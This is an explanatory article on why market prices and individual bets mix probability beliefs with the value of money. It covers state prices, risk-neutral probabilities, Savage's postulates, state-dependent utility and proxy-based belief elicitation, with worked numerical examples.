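# Separating beliefs from preferences in market prices

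## How a price mixes probability with the value of money

Separating beliefs from preferences in market prices is a problem in financial economics and decision theory. An observer sees what people pay today for money that arrives only if an uncertain event happens, and wants to know how likely those people think the event is. Suppose a contract that pays 1 if there is a recession next year trades at 0.30. Traders might pay that because they think a recession has a 30% chance. They might also pay the same price if they think a recession is considerably less likely but expect to be short of money during one, since the payout would be worth more to them then.

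Economists have known that prices mix probability with the value of money since the middle of the twentieth century, when Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu worked out how markets price payments that depend on an uncertain outcome. The mixture still causes trouble for people who want forecasts from prices. Central banks, for instance, watch financial markets to learn where investors think the economy is going. Lars Peter Hansen, who won the 2013 Nobel prize in economics for statistical methods used to test theories of asset prices, said in the Minneapolis Fed interview *Lars Peter Hansen* (2015) that asset prices depend on people's beliefs about the future and also on how people respond to uncertainty. He said the hard part is to disentangle the two.

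### States, state prices and marginal utility

A *state* is one complete way things could turn out. A *state price* is the price today of 1 unit of money paid only if a given state occurs. An *event contract*, the kind that prediction markets sell, pays 1 unit if a stated event occurs and nothing otherwise. Most events cover many states (a recession can be short or long, with or without inflation). The contract's price is the sum of the state prices for all the states in which it pays.

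*Marginal utility*, written u', is the value to a person of one more unit of money, given what they already have. Cochrane (2008), in *Financial Markets and the Real Economy*, calls it "hunger" and illustrates it with how much happier you would be if you found a dollar on the street. For most people, that depends on how much money they already have. Someone whose marginal utility falls as wealth rises is *risk averse*. She will turn down a coin flip for 50 because the 50 she might lose is worth more to her than the 50 she might win.

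The usual measure of how fast marginal utility falls is *relative risk aversion*, γ = −w·u''(w)/u'(w), where w is wealth and u'' is the slope of u'. It is roughly the percentage by which marginal utility rises when wealth drops by 1%. If γ is the same at every level of wealth, u'(w) is proportional to 1/w^γ. With γ = 0, a unit of money is worth the same at every level of wealth, and the person is indifferent to risk. Halving a person's wealth doubles the value of the next unit if γ = 1, which is logarithmic utility, and quadruples it if γ = 2.

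### One trader's choice

A trader has W₀ to spend today and will have Wₛ next year if state s occurs. She thinks state s has probability pₛ. She cares somewhat less about next year than about today, so she multiplies next year's utility by a discount factor β, usually a little below 1. Claims on state s cost πₛ each, and she can buy or sell as many as she likes.

Now let her consider buying a tiny extra amount, ε claims. Today she gives up ε·πₛ in money, which costs her ε·πₛ·u'(W₀) in utility. Next year she collects ε if state s occurs, and in that state the money is worth ε·u'(Wₛ) to her. It arrives only with probability pₛ and only after a year, so from where she stands today it counts for β·pₛ·ε·u'(Wₛ). If the gain is larger than the cost she should buy. But each purchase makes her richer in state s and so pushes u'(Wₛ) down, and at some point the next claim is no longer worth its price.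 If the cost was larger to begin with, she sells until the same thing happens from the other side. Where she stops, the two are equal, and cancelling ε leaves

πₛ = β × pₛ × u'(Wₛ) / u'(W₀)

This is the central formula of the subject. Dybvig and Ross (2003) derive it in *Arbitrage, State Prices and Portfolio Theory* as the condition for an optimal portfolio, with consumption in place of wealth. The difference is small in a model that ends next year, because the individual consumes everything he has at the final date, as in Pennacchi's *Consumption-Savings, State Pricing*.

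The *pricing kernel*, also called the stochastic discount factor, is the state price divided by the probability, πₛ/pₛ, in each state. For the trader above it equals β·u'(Wₛ)/u'(W₀), so it is high in the states where she expects to have little wealth. Cochrane points out that investors demand extra return from assets that pay badly when they have little wealth, not from assets merely because their value fluctuates. They accept a low average return on assets that pay well at such times, as householders do on fire insurance. An asset's *risk premium* is the part of its expected return that compensates its holder for risk, and it is negative for insurance-like assets.

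The derivation assumes that the trader maximises expected utility, faces no limits on buying or selling, and has the same utility function in every state. If the same wealth were worth more to her in one state than in another, u' would also need a subscript s. Traders with different beliefs, patience and attitudes to risk can all satisfy the formula at the same πₛ.

### State prices as probabilities

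Hardly anyone trades claims on single states under that name, but ordinary securities contain them. An example shows how to extract them. Suppose next year brings either a slump or normal times. A riskless bond costs 0.975 today and pays 1 in both states. A share costs 82.50 today and will be worth 100 in normal times and 50 in a slump.

An investor who buys one share for 82.50 and sells 50 bonds for 48.75 pays a net 33.75. In a slump the share is worth 50, which exactly covers the debt, and in normal times 50 is left over. This position therefore pays the same as 50 claims on normal times, so each claim must cost 33.75/50 = 0.675. Holding one claim on each state pays 1 for certain, as the bond does, so the slump claim must cost 0.975 − 0.675 = 0.30.

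Economists call a market complete when traders can build every state claim in this way. Chen and Kay (2026), in *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing*, note that state prices are unique only in a complete market. If traders had only the bond and no share, any two positive state prices adding up to 0.975 would fit the bond's price.

To turn state prices into something like probabilities, divide each by their sum. The results are the *risk-neutral probabilities*:

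q(slump) = 0.30/0.975 ≈ 0.31 and q(normal) = 0.675/0.975 ≈ 0.69

The risk-neutral probabilities q are positive and add up to 1, and the risk-neutral probability that either of two states occurs is the sum of their probabilities. The price of any asset in the market is then its average payoff under q, discounted at the riskless rate. For the share, 0.31 × 50 + 0.69 × 100 is about 84.6, and multiplying by 0.975 gives its price of 82.50.

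State prices are positive and add up to the price of the bond as long as no *arbitrage* is available, even if traders are confused or disagree wildly. An arbitrage is a trade that never costs its owner anything, today or in any state, and brings in money in at least one of them. If a state claim had a price of zero or less, anyone could take it for free and have a chance of being paid. If the bond cost more than a set of claims, one on each state, anyone could sell the bond, buy the claims, and keep the difference with no risk. If the bond cost less, the reverse trade would work. People who like money will make such trades until the opportunity is gone.

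Dybvig and Ross prove a general version with any finite number of states and securities. Each possible trade can be written as a list of the changes it makes to a trader's money today and in every state next year. Because traders can scale trades up or down and combine them, these lists form a flat surface through zero. A list is an arbitrage if it has no negative entry and at least one positive entry. If the surface contains no arbitrage, a theorem of geometry implies that there are weights, one for today and one for each state, that make every trade on the surface worth exactly zero and every arbitrage worth more than zero. The weights must therefore be positive. When they are scaled so that money today has weight 1, the others are state prices consistent with every security in the market.

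This proof assumes nothing about probabilities or tastes except which states are possible and that people prefer more money to less. Beliefs affect which prices the market arrives at, but one can compute q from the prices without knowing those beliefs. Dybvig and Ross also note that the absence of arbitrage is equivalent to the existence of some hypothetical agent who is content at the going prices, and that this agent can be an ordinary risk-averse one whose probabilities the theorist fixes in advance. So for nearly any belief, provided it gives every state some chance, there is a conceivable investor who holds it and sees no reason to trade further.

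The name "risk-neutral" comes from the investor with γ = 0, the only kind for whom q would be a belief. A *real-world probability* is the chance that a state actually occurs. Some users of q explain the difference clearly. From August 2010 to February 2017, the Minneapolis Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, published a series of reports with figures such as the probability of a 20% rise in the S&P 500 stock index over the coming year, all estimated from option prices. Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues explain in *Market-Based Probabilities*, on the bank's web page, that these are risk-neutral probabilities and that they account for how valuable resources will be in the future. Someone who read only the headline percentage could easily have mistaken it for a plain forecast.

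### Three beliefs behind one price

What, then, can one infer about the chance of a slump from a q of 0.31? Put the formula for state prices into the definition of q. The time discount and today's marginal utility are the same for every state, so they cancel:

qₛ = pₛ·u'(Wₛ) / (sum over all states k of pₖ·u'(Wₖ))

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) has the same expression, with states defined by the value of a stock index. q is belief weighted by marginal utility and rescaled to add up to 1.

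Three hypothetical investors each have 100 today and will have 100 in normal times or 50 in a slump. Anna has relative risk aversion of 2 and thinks a slump has probability 0.10. Ben has logarithmic utility and puts the probability at 0.18. Clara is risk-neutral and puts it at 0.31. Each investor's marginal utility in normal times is normalized to 1.

| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk aversion γ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
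| Believed probability of a slump, p | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Marginal utility in a slump, 2^γ | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Slump: p × marginal utility | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Normal times: (1 − p) × 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| q(slump) | 0.40/1.30 ≈ 0.308 | 0.36/1.18 ≈ 0.305 | 0.31/1.00 = 0.310 |

The small differences in the last row come only from rounding p. In odds the match is exact, because the risk-neutral odds of a slump are the believed odds times the ratio of marginal utilities. The market's odds are 4 to 9. Anna gets there from 1 to 9 multiplied by 4, Ben from 2 to 9 multiplied by 2, and Clara from 4 to 9 multiplied by 1. (Their exact beliefs are 1/10, 2/11 and 4/13.)

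Another security whose payoff depends only on which of the two states occurs can't separate them, because its price is a sum of the same two state prices, weighted by its payoffs. For example, an option to buy the share for 80 next year pays 20 in normal times and nothing in a slump, so its price is 20 × 0.675 = 13.50, whichever of the three is setting prices.

The overall level of prices does not settle which investor's story is right, because it adds both a number to match and an unknown. The number is the sum of the prices, which must equal the bond's price of 0.975, and the unknown is the time discount, β. With the exact beliefs, matching the bond price requires a β of 0.75 for Anna, 0.825 for Ben and 0.975 for Clara. A discount of 0.75 over a single year implies remarkable impatience, and an economist might well reject Anna's story for that reason, but that judgment would rest on a view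 about how patient people are.

Anna, Ben and Clara do disagree about whether the share is a bargain. Under Anna's probabilities, it will be worth 95 on average, a return of about 15% on the price of 82.50. Ben expects about 10%, and Clara expects 2.6%, the same as the riskless bond pays. Clara therefore sees no risk premium, while Anna sees a large one and considers it fair compensation for holding an asset that collapses when she is poor.

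None of these attitudes to risk is implausible. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates of relative risk aversion from 92 studies that infer it from people's saving and spending, and found that publication bias makes the published figures too high. In the preprint, they estimate a mean of about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance after correcting for this bias. That range is wide for inferring beliefs from prices. With γ = 7, halving wealth multiplies marginal utility by 128, so a q of 0.31 implies a believed slump probability of about 0.0035, or one year in 290.

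Halving wealth is a severe case, chosen to make the gap easy to see. If the slump cost investors only a tenth of their wealth, an investor with γ = 2 would have to believe its probability was about 0.26 to produce the same q of 0.31, so the two numbers would be fairly close. If wealth were the same in both states, the ratio of marginal utilities would be 1 and q would equal p at any level of risk aversion. The size of the problem therefore depends on how closely the event is tied to traders' wealth. It affects a contract on next year's stock market much more than a contract on who wins a literary prize.

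### Counting the unknowns

*Identification* is the question of whether the data, however plentiful, leave only one possible value for the quantity sought. Here we can answer it by counting. With n states there are n risk-neutral probabilities, but they add up to 1, so only n − 1 of them are free. The same is true of the unknown beliefs. Only the ratios of the marginal utilities matter, which adds another n − 1 unknowns. The observer therefore has n − 1 numbers from which to work out 2(n − 1). In the slump example this is one number for two unknowns, and the table shows three of the infinitely many solutions.

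A finer description of the world makes matters worse. Each new state brings one more price and two more unknowns.

*Misspecified Recovery* (Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman, 2015) counts the prices and unknowns for an economy that moves from state to state over time. Each price depends on both today's state and the state in which the claim pays, so an economy with n states has n × n state prices. The unknowns are n × (n − 1) free probabilities and n × n values of the pricing kernel. With ten states, the observer has 100 prices for 190 unknowns. Claims that pay several years ahead add no information in this setting, because their prices follow from the one-year prices by repeated multiplication.

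Different combinations of probabilities and pricing kernels can produce the same prices. Suppose the true probability of each state is multiplied by a positive number h, which can vary by state, chosen so that the new probabilities still add up to 1. If the pricing kernel in each state is divided by that state's h, the product of probability and kernel is unchanged, and so is every price. The same prices are therefore consistent with a trader who thinks a slump is twice as likely and whose kernel in a slump is half as high. *Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk* (2013) makes the corresponding point about a single agent, whose actions fit a continuous family of pairs of belief and utility equally well.

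A pricing kernel therefore has meaning only relative to a particular set of probabilities. In the example, Anna's kernel is 3 in a slump and 0.75 in normal times, while Clara's is 0.975 in both. Anyone who quotes q as the market's belief is assuming Clara's flat kernel, knowingly or not.

If the observer knew either the beliefs or the ratios of marginal utility, she could divide them out of q to get the other. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes finding the beliefs and finding the ratios as dual problems. Partial knowledge of the ratios may not be enough. Suppose the observer knows everyone's wealth in every state and is sure that relative risk aversion is constant. All n − 1 ratios then depend on the single number γ, but she still has n unknowns (γ and n − 1 probabilities) and only n − 1 prices, so each value of γ gives a different set of beliefs.

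### Probability, belief and value

People who ask what a price means may want to know any of three quantities. An insurer deciding how much money to set aside wants the real-world probability, the actual chance that the slump will occur. A central banker who wants to know whether the public is losing confidence needs the traders' *subjective probability*, how likely they think the slump is, which interests her just as much if they are mistaken. An economist estimating how much a slump would hurt wants the traders' values, meaning how much more a unit of money would be worth to them in a slump than in normal times.

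Economists often assume that investors' beliefs match the probabilities with which things really happen, an assumption called rational expectations. Borovička and colleagues distinguish the two and note that beliefs inferred from prices may be subjective and may not match the actual probabilities. Cochrane makes a related point by comparing two planets. Prices that would be perfectly rational on Earth, where consumption goes up and down, would be irrational on a Mars where it grew smoothly, and "you can't tell from the prices which planet you're on".

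The true frequency of slumps, traders' belief about it, and q can all differ. Suppose slumps occur one year in ten, and all traders are like Ben, with logarithmic utility and a belief that the chance is 0.18. The slump contract costs 0.30 and q is 0.31. A forecaster who treats q as a real-world probability will overstate the chance of a slump threefold. An economist who knows the true frequency, and assumes that traders know it too, will conclude that their relative risk aversion is 2 when it is actually 1, because she attributes their pessimism to risk aversion. Someone who knows that traders have logarithmic utility will infer their belief correctly, but if he uses it as a forecast, he will expect nearly twice as many slumps as will occur.

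## Why one person's bets do not reveal that person's beliefs

One person's bets may seem easier to interpret than market prices, because only her wealth and tastes matter and an experimenter can choose the bets. Between the 1920s and the 1950s, Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed the idea of inferring beliefs from bets, which Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs*, calls the betting approach. If someone would rather have a $100 prize depend on rain than on snow, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. Part of the approach's appeal is that it measures the beliefs people act on, which may differ from the ones they say they hold.

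### What the Dutch book theorem proves

In de Finetti's version, a person names a price for an event contract and agrees to buy or sell at that price. The price is her *betting quotient* for the event. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that she accepts one by one and that together lose her money whatever happens.

Suppose a bettor quotes 0.30 for rain at noon tomorrow, 0.30 for snow, and 0.50 for "rain or snow", and that it cannot rain and snow at once. A bookmaker sells her the rain and snow contracts for 0.60 in total and buys the "rain or snow" contract from her for 0.50. If it rains or snows, she collects 1 on one contract and pays out 1 on another. If it does neither, no contract pays. She loses 0.10 in every case. If she had quoted more than 0.60 for "rain or snow", the bookmaker would have made the opposite trades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives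 the general form of this example for any two events that cannot both happen.

Anyone whose quotients break the rules of probability is open to such a set of bets. This is the Dutch book theorem, and its converse also holds. If her quotients obey the rules, every bet at her prices has an average payoff of zero when she uses those quotients as probabilities. Any combination of the bets then also averages zero, so it cannot lose money in every case. This is the same no-arbitrage argument that makes risk-neutral probabilities add up to 1, applied to one person's prices.

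So consistent quotients behave like probabilities, but they are not necessarily the bettor's degrees of belief. The argument assumes a link between the two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and the theorem does not establish it. Anna, the risk-averse investor in the slump example, would quote about 0.31 for a slump and 0.69 for normal times. No bookmaker could exploit these quotes, even though she believes that a slump has a probability of 0.10.

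### How Savage gets a probability from choices

De Finetti's quotients match beliefs for people who are indifferent to risk. Savage wanted a method that would also work for people who care about risk. He started from preferences among *acts*, where an act is a list of what the person gets in each state, and stated seven postulates about those preferences. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy the postulates chooses as if maximising expected utility, with one utility function for all states and exactly one set of probabilities.

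Savage's third and fourth postulates matter most here. The third is that if she prefers $10 to $5, she also prefers to get $10 instead of $5 in the states that make up an event, with everything else unchanged. The exception is a *null* event, in which she does not care what she gets. The fourth is that the size of the prize does not affect which event she prefers to bet on. If she would rather bet on rain than on snow for a $100 prize, she would do the same for a $9 prize.

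The probabilities inferred from a person's bets are unique only if we assume that her utility function is the same in every state. This assumption is easy to overlook, and it causes most of the difficulty in inferring her beliefs from her bets.

### Dollars and yen

In a 1990 paper on state-dependent utility, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed how much depends on that qualification. Utility is state-dependent when the same sum of money is worth more in one state than in another. The paper's example has three states, in which a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen tomorrow.

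An experimenter who works in dollars offers the bettor three contracts, each paying $1 in a different one of the three states. The bettor is indifferent among them. The experimenter applies Savage's method and concludes that the bettor assigns each state a probability of 1/3.

A colleague who works in yen offers the bettor contracts that each pay 1,500 yen in one of the three states. She converts each payment into dollars at that state's exchange rate, so the payments are worth $15, $12 and $10 to her, and she is no longer indifferent between the contracts. To make her indifferent again, the colleague has to offer 125 yen in the second state and 150 in the third for every 100 yen in the first. If a yen has the same value in every state, these amounts balance only when the probabilities are in the ratio 1/100 to 1/125 to 1/150, which is 15 to 12 to 10.

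| Yen per dollar tomorrow | 100 | 125 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar value of 1,500 yen | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Probability inferred from dollar bets | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 |
| Probability inferred from yen bets | 15/37 ≈ 0.405 | 12/37 ≈ 0.324 | 10/37 ≈ 0.270 |

The bettor is consistent. Her choices among dollar contracts satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and so do her choices among yen contracts. No bookmaker can build a Dutch book by combining her yen and dollar bets, because each yen contract is just a dollar contract of a different size.

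If the two experimenters pooled their data, they would see that she prefers 110 yen to $1 in the first state, where the yen are worth $1.10, and prefers the dollar in the second, where the yen are worth 88 cents. That violates the third postulate, so at least one of the currencies changes in value to her from state to state. The experimenters can't tell which from her bets. Perhaps she lives in Chicago and the dollar figures match her beliefs. Someone who lives in Osaka could make the same bets and believe the yen figures, and someone who plans to spend the money in Paris might believe neither.

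### Any other belief fits the same choices

The currencies are a special case of a general result, the counterpart for one person's choices of the way different pricing kernels can fit the same prices. Write pₛ for a person's belief in state s and uₛ(x) for the value to her of receiving x in that state. She ranks acts by adding up pₛ·uₛ(xₛ) over the states, where xₛ is what the act pays in state s. Take any other set of probabilities p*ₛ that gives zero to the same states as pₛ does. In every state with a positive probability, define a new utility

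u*ₛ(x) = (pₛ/p*ₛ) × uₛ(x)

Multiplying u*ₛ(x) by the new probability p*ₛ gives p*ₛ·u*ₛ(x) = pₛ·uₛ(x). States with zero probability contribute nothing under either description. Every act therefore has the same total under both, so the person with belief p* and utility u* makes all the same choices as the person with belief p and utility u.

Moving from the dollar figures to the yen figures multiplies the utility of a dollar by 37/45, 37/36 and 37/30 in the three states. These factors are proportional to the exchange rates of 100, 125 and 150.

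Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, states the result slightly more generally, because adding a constant to the utility in each state or multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number also leaves every choice unchanged. He proves that once the belief is fixed, no other utilities fit the person's choices.

His running example is a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological disease, and may recover within a year. She is indifferent to risk and would pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. If a dollar is worth nine times as much to her if he recovers, because he can enjoy it with her, the same purchase implies that she thinks he has a 50% chance. If it is worth 81 times as much, the purchase implies a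 10% chance.

A constant utility is only a convenient way of writing down a person's preferences, and any of the equivalent descriptions predicts the person's bets equally well. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* attributes this point to some theorists, who think it doesn't matter whether bets reveal beliefs. The decision theorist Robert Nau has also argued that decisions do not require pure belief at all. But people often want to know someone's beliefs for reasons other than predicting that person's next bet. For example, an investor may ask a property expert where house prices are heading without caring whether the expert will buy a house.

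### The election expert and Mr Smith

Baccelli describes a foreigner who needs to know who will win an election in a remote country and consults a local expert. The expert thinks a certain candidate will win, but she regards his victory as such a disaster that no sum of money would matter to her afterwards. She will therefore pay nothing for a bet on him, and the foreigner who watches her bets will conclude that the candidate has no chance.

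Baccelli's main example comes from a letter that the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage. Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and his wife wants his opinion before she agrees to it. She asks a decision theorist to work out his opinion from his bets. If she lives, $x is worth x to him. Baccelli considers four ways her death might change that.

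| Mr Smith after her death | Value of $x to him then | His actual probability that she dies | Savage's postulates | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | Fourth fails | The likelier event depends on the prize |
| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | Third fails | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | All hold | She has no chance of dying |
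| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | All hold | She has a 1/3 chance of dying |

The cautious husband can bet either that his wife will die or that she will survive *and* a ball numbered 1 will be drawn from an urn holding balls 1 to 5. He gives the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/10. With a prize of $100, he prefers the second bet, because 1/10 × 100 = 10 is more than 1/2 × √100 = 5. With a prize of $9, he prefers to bet on her death, because 1/2 × √9 = 1.5 is more than 1/10 × 9 = 0.9. A decision theorist who inferred his beliefs from these bets would get opposite rankings of which event is more likely, even though his beliefs did not change. As Baccelli notes, the fourth postulate in effect requires the same attitude to risk in every state, yet it is not irrational to become more careful after a bereavement.

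The ascetic would give up worldly goods if his wife died, and money would then be a burden to him. He would therefore prefer a bet that pays $1 if an impossible event happens to one that pays $1 if she dies.

The decision theorist can see that something has gone wrong in both of these cases, but not with the other two husbands. The downhearted Mr Smith enjoys everything half as much after his wife's death, so he values a bet on her survival at twice the price of a bet on her death. His choices are consistent, and the theorist reports a 2/3 chance of survival to his wife, although he believes the chance is 1/2. Savage's theorem guarantees that some constant utility function fits Mr Smith's choices, but not that this function is his own.

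The examples of the devastated husband and the election expert take the problem further than the rescaling result, which keeps zero-probability states at zero. If a person doesn't care what he gets in some state, his choices look the same whether he gives it a probability of zero or a half. Baccelli concludes that, even when all the postulates hold, the only safe inference about belief is that a person gives an event some probability above zero if his choices respond to what he gets in it.

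### Bettors whose wealth already depends on the event

A bettor's bets can mislead even if her feelings don't change, because she may own something that will be worth more in one state than in another. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, reprint an analysis by Kadane and Robert Winkler of how this affects three ways of measuring an expert's probability.

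In the lottery procedure, the expert chooses between a prize if the event occurs and the same prize with a known chance r, and the experimenter adjusts r until she is indifferent. Under a scoring rule, her payment depends on how close her stated probability is to the outcome. A promissory note pays a fixed sum if the event occurs, and she states how much she would pay for it.

If her utility is proportional to money, the lottery, the scoring rule and the note all reveal her true belief. If her utility is curved but she has no other stake in the event, the lottery still works, while the scoring rule and the note are accurate only in the limit as the payments shrink to zero. If her utility is curved and she has other stakes, all three can misstate her belief.

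A short calculation shows how the lottery fails. Let p be her belief that the event will occur. Swapping the bet for the lottery costs her a chance 1 − r of the prize if the event occurs, and gains her a chance r of it if the event does not. At the point of indifference the two balance, so

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × (utility the prize adds if the event occurs)/(utility it adds if not)

If her wealth is the same either way, the last ratio is 1 and r equals p, however risk-averse she is. Ben, from the slump example, has logarithmic utility and a belief of 0.18. A prize of 10 adds almost twice as much utility when he has 50 as when he has 100, so the lottery procedure would give 0.30 as his belief. A smaller prize does not help, because the reported figure moves towards the risk-neutral probability, 0.31, as the prize shrinks.

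Kadane and colleagues found particularly extreme results in an example with a market at equilibrium. The case of Anna, Ben and Clara suggests how that can happen. All three have already traded until one more slump contract is worth exactly its price to them. If an experimenter offered each of them a tiny bet on a slump, she would therefore get the market price, 0.31, as the answer from all three, even though their beliefs range from 0.10 to 0.31.

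An experimenter could correct for all this if she knew the expert's wealth in each state and attitude to risk, but experimenters usually do not have this information. Tsakas mentions institutional investors whose portfolios are hidden from those who follow their forecasts, and professional gamblers who may hold offsetting bets elsewhere.

### Assuming that money is worth the same everywhere

Savage picked the description with constant utility and treated its probabilities as the person's beliefs, as most applied work still does. Tsakas shows that this approach underlies the quadratic scoring rule, a popular method that pays a fixed sum minus a penalty for the squared error of the report. If the woman in his example thinks her husband has a 10% chance of recovery and values a dollar 81 times as much if he recovers, she maximises her expected utility by reporting 90%.

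The convention requires no extra data, and it is hard to fault for an event that does not otherwise affect the bettor, such as a stranger's coin toss. For Mr Smith, it assumes away the point in dispute. Savage's answer to Aumann was to redescribe the prizes, so that "$50 and she has died" and "$50 and she has lived" count as different things. But his theorem needs preferences over every assignment of prizes to states, so, as Baccelli observes, Mr Smith would have to rank an act that gives him "$50 and she has lived" in the states where she dies. Redescription also rules out state-dependent utility by definition, even where nobody doubts that it exists, as in health insurance. Savage admitted in the same correspondence that the problem was serious, and said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

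### Asking about choices that nobody could make

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed measuring the utilities separately and dividing them out. They first record ordinary preferences among acts whose prizes may be lotteries with known odds. These preferences give the product pₛ·uₛ(x) for each state, but not the probability pₛ or the utility uₛ(x) separately.

They then ask about hypothetical lotteries over combinations of a state and a sum of money, with stated probabilities. Mr Smith might compare two lotteries in which his wife has an even chance of surviving. The first pays him $50 if she lives and nothing if she dies. The second pays him nothing if she lives and $100 if she dies. The downhearted Mr Smith is indifferent between them. Because the odds are given, his answer doesn't depend on his own view of the operation, so it shows that a dollar is worth half as much to him if she dies.

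The last step requires that his hypothetical and ordinary preferences agree within each state. If they do, we can find his beliefs by division. An extra dollar counts for 0.50 in his ordinary choices if she lives and 0.25 if she dies. Dividing these by the dollar's utilities, 1 and 0.5, gives a probability of 1/2 for each state. The same procedure recovers the beliefs of the cautious and the ascetic husbands, but not the devastated husband's probability. It shows only that he ignores bets on her death because he would not care about the money, not because he thinks she is safe.

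The drawback of this solution is that it relies on answers to hypothetical questions, not on actual choices. The example above at least keeps the odds of survival the same in both lotteries, so one can imagine a Mr Smith who believes those odds and has to choose between the lotteries. But Baccelli reports that comparisons at a single set of odds do not determine beliefs uniquely, so the method also needs comparisons such as "$100 and the operation has succeeded" against "$0 and the operation has failed". No one can offer Mr Smith that choice or pay him according to his answer.

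Jacques Drèze instead studied people who can influence the event they bet on, such as an archer betting on his own aim. The archer's actions once he holds a bet provide information that a passive bettor's choices don't. This doesn't help with Mr Smith, who can't influence the operation.

### Betting on something else

Tsakas uses ordinary bets, but has the person bet on a second event, which he calls a proxy. In his example, the paralysed man joins a trial of a drug that may speed recovery. The man is equally likely to get the drug or a placebo, and his wife knows these odds but not which he receives.

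The experimenter asks her how likely it is that he had the drug, first supposing he recovers and then supposing he stays paralysed. She is paid for the accuracy of the first answer only if he recovers, and for the second only if he doesn't. Money may be worth far more to her in one case than in the other, but within each case it is worth the same whichever pill he took. Its value therefore scales all her possible rewards in that case equally and doesn't affect her best answer.

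Suppose she answers 0.80 and 0.40. Let m be the probability of recovery that she holds when she takes the trial into account. Her overall probability that he got the drug must be 0.50, so

0.80m + 0.40(1 − m) = 0.50

which gives m = 0.25. The rest is multiplication.

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

If he got the placebo, she thinks his chance of recovery is 0.05/0.50 = 0.10. A placebo doesn't change that chance, so 0.10 was also her estimate before anyone mentioned a trial.

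The method rests on four conditions. First, she must not care which pill he took once she knows whether he recovered, a condition that would fail if the drug had unpleasant side effects. Second, some outcome of the proxy, here the placebo, must leave her original belief unchanged. Third, her probability for the proxy must match the announced odds. Fourth, she must think the drug makes a difference, since otherwise her two answers would be equal and any value of m would fit. With more than two states, this last condition becomes that her answers must be linearly independent, and the proxy needs at least as many outcomes as there are states. Tsakas proves that, given the first three conditions, the bets identify her belief exactly when the fourth holds.

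Such trials are not always available, so he also shows how to build a proxy. The experimenter collects predictions from a group of doctors and puts a green ball in an urn for each who expects recovery and a red one for each who doesn't. She adds uninformative filler balls, half of them green and half red, and draws one ball from the urn. She tells the wife its colour and the share of balls of that colour that represent real predictions. The proxy is whether the drawn ball was a real prediction or a filler. The experimenter would need to make sure the wife cannot infer from the announced share how many doctors were optimistic, because that would change her belief. One could do the same with partisan voters and an opinion poll.

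Small errors in the answers can change the inferred belief considerably. If the wife answered 0.45 instead of 0.40 to the second question, the inferred belief would fall from 0.10 to about 0.06. The problem is worse when the proxy is only weakly related to the event. Answers of 0.55 and 0.45 imply a belief of 0.45, while 0.55 and 0.49 imply 0.15. Tsakas compares proxies to instrumental variables, which economists use to estimate the effect of one thing on another through a third, and weak instruments are notorious for the same problem. He also lists practical obstacles that he leaves to others, such as people's mistakes in updating their beliefs and their difficulty reasoning about "if he recovers".

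### Can choices ever be enough?

Baccelli argues that choices alone cannot provide a complete solution when the bettor has no influence on the event. In cases like the downhearted husband's, this follows from the rescaling result, since different beliefs can produce identical choices. For cases that violate Savage's postulates, he gives the harder example of a person for whom $x is worth x in one event, −x in another, √x in a third and −√x in a fourth. Her preferences in the four events have so little in common that comparing bets across them seems hopeless. He knew of no way to infer her beliefs from her choices and thought it unlikely that one existed.

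Tsakas's method appears to be a counterexample. It uses only bets that an experimenter can offer and pay out, and it never compares money across events. With a suitable proxy, it would work even for the person with four utility functions, as long as the experimenter accounts for the events in which she would rather lose money than win it.

The rescaling result also applies to the enlarged problem. Suppose that, if her husband recovers, the wife values money twice as much when he took the placebo as when he took the drug. Her answer of 0.80 would then correspond to a true belief of 0.89, and her belief in his recovery would be about 0.045 instead of 0.10, but she would make all the same bets. The experimenter excludes this possibility by assuming that the wife doesn't care about the pill. This assumption concerns how she would compare "$50, recovered, drug" with "$50, recovered, placebo",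 but she cannot choose between those, just as Mr Smith cannot choose whether his wife survives. Tsakas acknowledges that ordinary choices cannot confirm this condition or the ones about the placebo and the announced odds.

So Baccelli is right that the missing information has to come from outside the person's choices. He is less convincing when he says that the record of preferences must include answers about impossible choices, because an assumption can supply the missing information instead. The assumption that a wife doesn't care which pill cured her husband is also far easier to accept than the assumption that she values money equally whether or not he can walk.

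The proxy method does not work for the election expert because it requires her to bet on something that pays only if the candidate she dreads wins, and she does not care what she is paid if that happens. An experimenter would first have to find a prize that still mattered to her.

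## How beliefs, wealth and risk attitudes combine in a prediction-market price

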